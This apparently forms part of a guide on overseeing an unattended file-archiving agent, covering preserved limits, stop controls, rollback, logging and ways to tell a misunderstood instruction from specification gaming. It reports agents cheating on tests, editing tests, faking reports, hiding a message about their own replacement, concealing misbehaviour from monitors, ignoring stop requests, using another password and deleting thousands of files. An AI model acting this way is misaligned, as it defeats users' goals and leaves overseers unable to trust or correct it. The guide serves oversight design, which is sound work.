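### Keeping the limits in force

The simplest protection against a lossy summary is to store the limits outside the conversation. In Chen's tests, violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. So telling an agent to remember a rule may offer little protection if the harness summarises the agent's memory.

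The manager should keep her instruction in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and schedule a fresh session each night that loads the file. Starting a fresh session also prevents the harness from summarising its own summaries for weeks. In Chen's tests, violations reached 78% after four rounds of summarising.

If a long run still needs summaries before morning, the harness can repeat the limits after each one, and the archive program can repeat them before each batch of moves. When the harness reinserted the rule word for word after each summary, Chen's agents never broke it and still completed 99% of the actions it allowed. Wang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their inbox, where repeating the limit in the first message after the summary reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary may still have described deleting emails as the task, which would have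 conflicted with the repeated limit. Reminders are worth including, but the archive program should still refuse any permanent action.

Software can collect the limits that people state in conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of limits, which the harness attached to each summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the limits. With summaries alone, a model chose the compliant answer to a two-option question about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the list, it did so 93% to 96% of the time. Somebody also has to remove a limit from the list when the user withdraws it, or the agent will keep obeying it.

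Expiry dates protect against forgotten permissions. The account system should have ended the access to Accounts the next morning, since an agent that has lost track of the date can't be relied on to stop. A permission should lapse unless she renews it, but a prohibition should stay in force until she removes it. If "don't delete anything" expired on 31 March but the account kept working, she would be less safe from 1 April.

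Each expiry date also creates work. If the manager has to renew 20 permissions every month, she will soon approve them without reading them, as people do with other requests. One expiry date for the whole job, plus an earlier one for any temporary access, is probably enough.

Some changes shouldn't wait for the expiry date. She should reconfirm the instruction when:

- the firm moves the drive to another server or changes how long the archive keeps files;
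- a new department or a new kind of project starts using the folders;
- somebody else takes over responsibility for the job;
- the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

Reconfirming can take five minutes. The archive program makes a new preview list, the manager reads the folders that weren't on the last one, and the job stays paused until she approves. Finding out about the change is harder, because the agent may not be able to see the contractor's new setting on the Archive disk. She can ask the contractor to warn her, but people forget such requests. As a fallback, the archive program can check before each run that a dummy file she put in the archive on the first night is still there, and stop the job if it is gone. She should also have the program add a new dummy file every week, so that the check can detect a change in how long the disk keeps files, whichever files the change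 affects.

### A correct reading and a wrong picture of the disk

None of this would have prevented the September 2026 deletion described earlier. Claude Code followed linked folders, called junctions, into a developer's original files, even though it seems to have understood that it should leave them alone.

The agent wrote its own script to delete the old test copy. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was designed not to follow symbolic links, a common way of making one folder point to another. But this safeguard didn't cover junctions, which are a different kind of link. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 48,218 live files along with the test copy.

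TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the deletion only as alleged, but the technical explanation is plausible and shows why an overseer can't rely on intent alone. If the developer had asked the agent to restate its task, the agent would probably have said it would delete the test copy and leave the originals alone. A plan that said "delete the old copy without following links" would also have looked fine.

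A preview of the files would have been much more useful. The test copy contained 7,332 files, so a list of 55,550 would have been an obvious warning, even to someone who didn't know what a junction was. An account that could read the original files but not change them would have prevented the loss even if nobody had noticed the mistake. This restriction must cover the scripts an agent writes as well as its built-in tools for editing files.

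The manager's instruction has the same problem. It tells the agent to stay out of folders that other teams have linked into hers, but the agent can understand this and still fail to recognise a link. Before the first run, she could ask the contractor to create one link of each kind used on the drive, each pointing to a folder of dummy files. If a dummy file appears on the preview list, the program doesn't recognise the kind of link that led to it.

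### Stopping the agent

Yue was watching when her agent went wrong, but she still had to run to another machine to stop it. TechRadar reports that the agent kept going even though she told it to stop. A message is a weak way to stop an agent because the harness may not deliver it until the current step ends, and the model must then interpret it correctly and comply.

A better control works without the agent's cooperation. The manager could disable the account the agent uses on the shared drive, which would cut off its access regardless of what it had understood or forgotten. She should be able to do this from her phone, and a colleague should know how to do it when she is on holiday.

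Closing the chat window or cancelling tonight's run may not stop an agent's work, because a script can keep running in the background and the schedule will start the job again tomorrow. Disabling the agent's account stops both, unless the agent can find another password, as the agent at PocketOS did. Some systems also let an open connection continue after the account is disabled. The manager can test for this by having the agent copy a large folder of dummy files, disabling its account halfway through and timing how long the copying continues.

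The time matters because agents are fast:

files affected = files per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Claude Code's script deleted about 540 files a second. If the developer had needed one minute to notice and reach a stop button, the script would have deleted more than 32,000 files. If the manager's archive program moves one file every ten seconds, it moves only six files in a minute. At that speed, 200 files take 33 minutes, which is fine for a job that can run all night. Slowing the agent down may therefore limit the damage more than improving the stop button.

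Nobody will be there to stop the job at midnight, and even experienced users of Claude Code interrupted only about 9% of its turns. The archive program should therefore halt the job automatically if the agent tries to go past 200 files, if a file's real location is outside Projects and Marketing, or if a copy in the archive doesn't match the original. The job should then stay halted until a person, not the agent, restarts it.

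Stopping halfway can itself cause damage. If the agent has renamed a folder but not updated the links in the project documents, the designers will find broken layouts in the morning. If it has only copied a file and not yet removed the original, the result is at worst a duplicate. Unattended work should therefore consist of small steps that each leave the drive usable. When renaming folders, the agent should fix one folder's links before it starts on the next.

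### Undoing the work

Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues include any way to roll back decisions affected by an agent's stored state, which makes rollback the rarest of the ten operations they looked for. By comparison, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeded after state became corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues describe the counts as estimates for the works they coded, not a census. But they searched specifically for research on rollback and governance, so a focus on memory research is unlikely to explain the shortage.

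The manager is better off than this number suggests, because backup software could restore files long before language models existed. Research on agents is thin on a harder problem, which is working out everything that followed from one bad record. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback, and a single mistake on the shared drive may need all of them:

| What someone has to reverse | Example on the shared drive |
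|---|---|
| The agent's stored state | The note that says "Samples are finished work" |
| A partly finished job | Folders the agent has renamed and links it has changed |
| An effect outside the system | An email telling a client that the firm no longer has a brochure |

If the manager puts the paper textures back in Projects/Samples but leaves the note unchanged, the agent will move them again the next night, so she has to correct the note before she restarts the job. The email can't be undone, and the firm can only send a correction. An agent that tidies files doesn't need to write to clients, so its account shouldn't have permission to email them.

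#### Staging deletions

If the firm eventually needs to delete files, the agent should only propose which ones. The archive program can then move them to a holding folder that the agent can't open. A separate program with its own account empties the folder after a waiting period, and only once the reviewer has approved the list.

The waiting period is the retention period *R* in the earlier cost formula, and it should be longer than people take to notice a missing file. For most project files, 90 days might be enough, but the template for annual reports could sit in the holding folder for 11 months before anyone looked for it. The manager could set a longer period for files that staff use once a year, or never let the agent propose them for removal.

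A recycle bin is a poor substitute, since a script that deletes files directly usually bypasses it.

#### Keeping a separate backup

The file history that Claude Code's script destroyed was stored in Git, which programmers use to track changes, on the same computer as the files. A surviving index listed 7,221 file paths, but the contents were gone. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local Git repository from an independent backup. Many Reddit users blamed the developer for having no remote copy. A remote copy would have made recovery much easier, but it wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

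A copy in a synchronised folder may not be independent either, because the software also copies deletions. The manager needs a backup that keeps earlier versions and that the agent's account can't reach. She also needs to be able to restore single files, because restoring the whole drive would erase her colleagues' work since the last backup. If a designer has since saved a new file under the old name, the restored version should go beside it instead of replacing it.

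#### Logging the reason for each action

To restore only the right files, she has to know which ones the agent moved because of a particular mistake. An ordinary log records what moved and when. Ding and colleagues want every action to carry a link back to the records that justified it. An entry might look like this, with illustrative details:

> 3 March, 23:12. Moved Projects/Samples/linen.tif to Archive/Projects/Samples. Instruction: version 3, files unopened for 12 months. Stored answer used: 12 January, "Samples are finished work." Approval: none required.

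When a designer complains about one missing texture, the manager can search for the answer of 12 January and restore everything the agent moved because of it. She can also see that the answer was to a question about a different folder. Without the entry, she would have to guess which of several hundred moves had the same cause.

The archive program should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. The program can verify the time, the file and the version of the instruction, but it has only the agent's word that the agent relied on the stored answer. It can improve the evidence by refusing any move unless the agent names a rule or answer, and by checking that a named answer covers the folder. That check would have stopped the move in this entry, because the answer of 12 January applied only to Marketing/Samples.

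## Telling a misunderstood instruction from specification gaming

The manager can't tell from the log whether the agent believed that a rule applied or named it only because the archive program required one, and the right fix depends on which it was.

Suppose three different agents each send her the same message one Monday: "500 GB free." The details are illustrative.

- The first agent has her original sentence and takes "old" to mean unedited for a year. It has archived the letter template that staff open every morning.
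- The second was told to maximise free space. It has deleted the designers' current video, because nothing else frees so much space so quickly.
- The third has her full instruction, with its target and its limits. It ran out of old files at 380 GB and edited the storage report to read 500.

The first agent misunderstood her. The other two engaged in *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, which means satisfying the wording or the measure of a task while defeating its purpose. This doesn't require bad faith. The second agent may not have known that anyone needed the video, in which case the fault lies in a mis-specified instruction, but the third agent knew what she wanted and faked it.

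Real cases are less tidy. If the third agent had moved 120 GB into a folder that the storage report leaves out, she might reasonably think it had misunderstood which folders counted. She can try four tests, and these are the results she would expect:

| Test | Misread "old" | Told to maximise space | Altered the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what she intended | Gives the wrong reading | May repeat the goal or describe her real aim | Describes her real aim |
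| Clarify and rerun | Stops | Stops once the goal covers useful files | May carry on by another route |
| Change the measure | Little change | Follows the new measure | Changes when it can't edit the report |
| Look for concealment | None | Usually none | False or missing records |

Each of them can mislead her.

### Asking what the user intended

The manager can ask the agent what she wanted and whether its actions fit. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried this with OpenAI's model o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program, and a scorer compared its output with a known answer. o3's code found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated, and also stopped the scorer from timing the program properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention,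 and it said no every time.

A misunderstanding is a poor explanation for that case. But a model that can judge a plan when asked may not have made the same judgement while it was working, and the question is a hint that something is wrong. The manager should also ask a fresh session that has her instruction but no record of what the first session did. If both sessions describe her aim correctly, the wording probably wasn't the problem.

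When a model is asked whether its exploit was what the user wanted, a "yes" is no easier to interpret than a "no". On some tasks, o3 reliably said yes, and it may have been mistaken or defending itself.

METR also found cases that it couldn't classify with confidence. In one coding task, the agent often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed it had been given. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't clearly cheating. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left that task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

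### Clarifying and running the job again

If the agent stops archiving templates after the manager explains what "old" means, that suggests it had misunderstood the instruction, but the evidence on this test is mixed.

METR added extra instructions to a task that o3 often gamed, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to game it in 14 of 20 runs. METR tested only one model on one task here, and concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived. Separately, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 was the most prone to such behavior of five models, and often engaged in it even when instructed not to.

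In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the description. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

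The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, but it was impossible to do both. An agent that chose the tests may have misjudged which mattered more, or it may have known that the description did and ignored it until the prompt ruled that out. The fall from 92% to 1% fits both explanations, so an improvement after clarification doesn't prove that the agent had misunderstood. Clarification also worked much less well on larger repairs to real software, where a similar change of prompt reduced the rate at which GPT-5 chose the tests only from 66% to 54%.

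If nothing improves, the manager still can't be sure the agent is gaming. The harness may have dropped her clarification from a summary, or the agent may be unable to do the job honestly. She can rule out some of these explanations by repeating the test a few times and giving the agent an honest way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

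*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a version closer to office work. An agent had to complete several data-entry tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. An automatic check would accept any answer in the right format, and some models invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. When the prompt told models to skip a task they couldn't solve, every model except Grok gamed the check less than 3% of the time, and Grok did so 7% of the time. The manager's permission to stop short of 500 GB likewise gives the agent an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished.

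### Changing the measure

She can also keep the instruction the same and change the measure of success. On a copy of the drive, she could run the job once with a storage report that the agent can edit and once with a report that only the archive program can write. An agent that has misread "old" will archive the template both times. An agent that relies on editing the report will have to miss the target the second time or find another way to cheat.

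Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built comparisons of this kind into two of their eight settings. In one, a model screens a user's email and decides what the user should read. A colleague writes to recommend replacing either the user's Slack assistant or the email assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers counted only how much more often the model hid the message about replacing itself. This comparison rules out many innocent explanations, since a model that merely classifies such messages as unimportant would hide both. It doesn't show whether the model was aiming for high ratings or trying to avoid replacement.

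When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original versions of the tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those original tasks. It also stopped them from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main method of cheating, but some agents still wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

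A new measure can also correct a misunderstanding by accident. If the manager starts counting complaints about missing files, an agent that interpreted "old" too broadly learns that people still use some of those files. Its behaviour will change, and she may wrongly conclude that it had been gaming the score.

### Looking for concealment

An agent that has misread an instruction has little reason to hide what it did. The manager can compare the agent's account with records the agent can't edit, such as the archive program's log and the disk's figure for free space. The best evidence against the third agent is the 120 GB difference between its storage report and the disk's figure.

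Concealment is much stronger evidence of gaming than openness is of a misunderstanding. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 usually described its exploits openly in both its output and its reasoning. An incomplete record also doesn't necessarily show concealment, because a summary may have left something out.

A plausible excuse is harder to deal with than a false record. In one ImpossibleBench task, an agent had to stop some software from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the old name and said this kept the software compatible with older versions. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their automatic monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software repairs,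 so the manager shouldn't expect another model to settle a complicated case.

Newer models may hide more of their misbehaviour. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported cheating and concealment. Incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

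When the tests disagree, the manager can clarify the instruction and also move the storage report where the agent can't access it. Doing both takes little effort and helps whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or gamed it, so she doesn't have to decide which happened.

### When a goal leaves something out

The second agent can ruin the drive without hiding anything or misreading the instruction. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The agent keeps making changes that advance its goal.

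If this process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something in its goal and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with four attributes, but two are enough. Let *s* be the score for free space and *f* the score for useful files kept, each from 0 to 10. The manager's total value is *s* + *f*, but the agent's goal contains only *s*. The size of the drive limits the scores to *s*² + *f*² ≤ 100. The agent can first raise *s* by removing junk, which lowers *f* only a little, but the last gains in *s* lower *f* a great deal.

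| Free space *s* | Useful files *f* | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 6 | 8 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

The job helps at first, so a manager who checked it only after the early nights would be pleased. By the end, she is worse off than before the job started.

Her loss stops at 10 in this example because *f* can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, in which the person can end up below any level of value one cares to name. It needs two conditions:

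1. For any level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The manager can address the second condition by allowing the agent only to archive files, which limits how many useful files can be lost. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues its goal as far as possible, so "free 500 GB, then stop" is much safer than "maximise free space", even though neither instruction mentions useful files.

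#### Updating the goal during the work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either change the goal or switch the agent off. These checks guarantee nothing by themselves, because in the worst case the agent destroys many files to free a tiny amount of space before the first check. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

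They can guarantee an improvement if three more things are true. The agent has to be "efficient", meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as its goal requires. It has to change the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The goal also has to contain the attributes that matter most at the moment, which they measure by sensitivity:

sensitivity = extra value from a little more of the attribute ÷ extra resources it uses

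They also assume diminishing returns. In the example, the sensitivity is 1/(2*s*) for space and 1/(2*f*) for useful files. These start at 0.25 and 0.05, so the manager is right to ask for space. The sensitivities are equal when space and useful files are both 7.07. Once space passes that point, she should stop the agent or change its goal. If the agent gains one point of space each night and she checks after five nights, she finds a total of 14.14. The total is 13.36 after seven nights and 10 after eight.

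All this depends on the manager seeing the real state of the drive. If the third agent has edited the storage report, she will update the goal based on a false figure, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose, as a remedy, holding every omitted attribute constant, so that any progress on the goal is a real gain. The manager's ban on deleting, renaming and editing is a rough version of this. They acknowledge that a complete version would be difficult, because the list of things to leave alone is long and nobody knows all of it.

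### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent could also treat its goal as possibly incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a goal for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava. Her goal doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the goal as an observation about what Alice wants, made while she had a particular setting in mind. There was no lava in that setting. She would have written the same goal whether she hated lava or didn't care about it, so the goal contains no information about lava. They express this as

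P(stated goal | true goal, setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at writing goals. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for inferring a cause from evidence, to estimate what she really wants.

The same reasoning applies to "old", which could mean unedited for a year or unopened for a year. Suppose the agent thinks the two readings are equally likely, and in January they cover the same files. The manager's instruction fits both equally well, so the agent should stay at 50–50. In June, a price list that staff open daily reaches a year without an edit, and the readings cover different files for the first time. The five months without a complaint should not have changed the agent's estimate, because no complaint could have shown which reading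 the manager meant.

In small simulated worlds, this method combined with cautious planning kept the robot out of the lava and away from places where two of its sensors gave conflicting readings. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a further step in which the system asks the user about situations where it is highly uncertain.

The calculation would be harder for an office agent. It requires a list of what the manager might want and a description of the setting she had in mind, and it had to be approximated even in the simulations. The basic idea is still useful for the second agent, which could ask what the drive looked like when she requested more space. It wouldn't help the third agent much, because that agent had already worked out what she wanted.

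### Why an unsure agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to let a person stop it. The agent can act at once, which is worth *U* to the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

The agent doesn't know *U*, but it wants whatever is best for the person. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting gives the agent the better of *U* and 0 in every case. Without her, it has to choose on the average:

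E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side can't be smaller, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This is the earlier value-of-information rule for the case where getting an answer has no downside.

Suppose the agent wants to archive a folder. Archiving it has an 80% chance of being worth $50 to the manager and a 20% chance of costing her $100. Acting at once is worth $20 on average ($40 − $20). Waiting for her to review the proposal is worth $40 if she never makes a mistake. These figures and the variations below are illustrative.

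#### When the person makes mistakes

If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth $40 − $60*e*. The agent does better by acting without her if she is wrong more than a third of the time. This threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent were 98% sure that the move was good, the threshold would be about 4%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact condition for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

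gain from deferring = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. Deferring is worthwhile only when the first term is larger. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with whether the car is driving well, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

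Approval fatigue has the same effect. Suppose the manager approves 97% of good proposals and 86% of bad ones. These are roughly the rates at which Claude Code's users approved ordinary requests and Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Waiting for her is then worth $21.60, only $1.60 more than acting at once, and interrupting her would cost more than $1.60. An agent that correctly estimated how carefully she reads would have almost no reason to ask.

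*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent working with a person who makes mistakes will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But an agent that is too uncertain gets little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should match the agent's uncertainty to what it doesn't know.

Their model covers a single decision, in which the person's choice is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide.

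A more serious limit in applying the model to the shared drive is that it assumes the agent is trying to do what is good for the person. If the agent is instead trying to get a high figure in the storage report, the inequality gives it no reason to defer, because letting the manager check could only lower its score.

### What training and scoring contribute

Agents may learn to pursue high scores because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including exploits.

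Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits with much of the training being coding and maths.

Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The researchers also warn that their tasks may contain ambiguities they didn't notice. But in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, so the intended behaviour must have been possible to work out. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started at a low rate. This instruction didn't eliminate gaming, and a manager would rarely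 know the exploit in advance.

How often a model games its tasks also depends on what it can see. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program for the second set.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of such runs can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the length is the time a person would need, so it doesn't measure how long the agent can run. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

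| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. An overseer deciding how much work to trust an agent with has the same difficulty, because a record of completed jobs means little until somebody has checked how the agent completed them.

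Agents can also study how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

### What clarification can fix

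Clarification is the right remedy for the first agent. Once the manager tells it that "old" means unopened, it has no reason to touch the template. Clarification can also help the second agent, provided the manager changes the goal as well as explaining it, as she does in her rewritten instruction.

The third agent already understood her instruction. A stricter one may still help, as it did with GPT-5 on the short problems, but she shouldn't rely on it. Removing the agent's access to the storage report and using the archive program's own figure for free space is more reliable. She can't retrain the model, so reducing its tendency to game tasks is up to the developer.

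METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites OpenAI's finding that models trained this way sometimes just cheat more cleverly. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring and then fixing that flaw, without penalising the model. This is slower, but it doesn't teach the model to hide its cheating.

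### When approval becomes the target

The manager's approval is also an imperfect measure. She wants a well-kept drive, but she bases her approval on what she can see, usually a plan, a summary and a few examples. If a developer trains agents on approvals like hers, training will reinforce whatever leads people to approve, including good work but also confident wording and summaries that leave out difficult folders.

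This is the two-attribute example again, with a convincing report replacing free space and good work replacing useful files. At first, the two improve together, because the easiest way to write a more convincing report is to do a better job. Later, the agent can gain more by polishing the report than by improving the work. METR expects something similar wherever a judge decides the reward, even without an automatic score, because a model can learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wanted.

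Specification gaming can happen without any training. Suppose the manager wrongly approves one bad plan in ten, and the agent rewords a rejected plan and submits it again. If she judges each version afresh, there is a 52% chance (1 − 0.9^7) that she will have approved it after seven attempts. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the agent only has to keep trying until something passes, which is what people usually want from a persistent agent.

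She can limit the number of resubmissions and have the archive program show her the earlier refusals beside each new version. Some of her checks should also not rely on anything the agent writes. On Mondays, she can open the files and ask a designer whether anything is missing before she reads the agent's summary.
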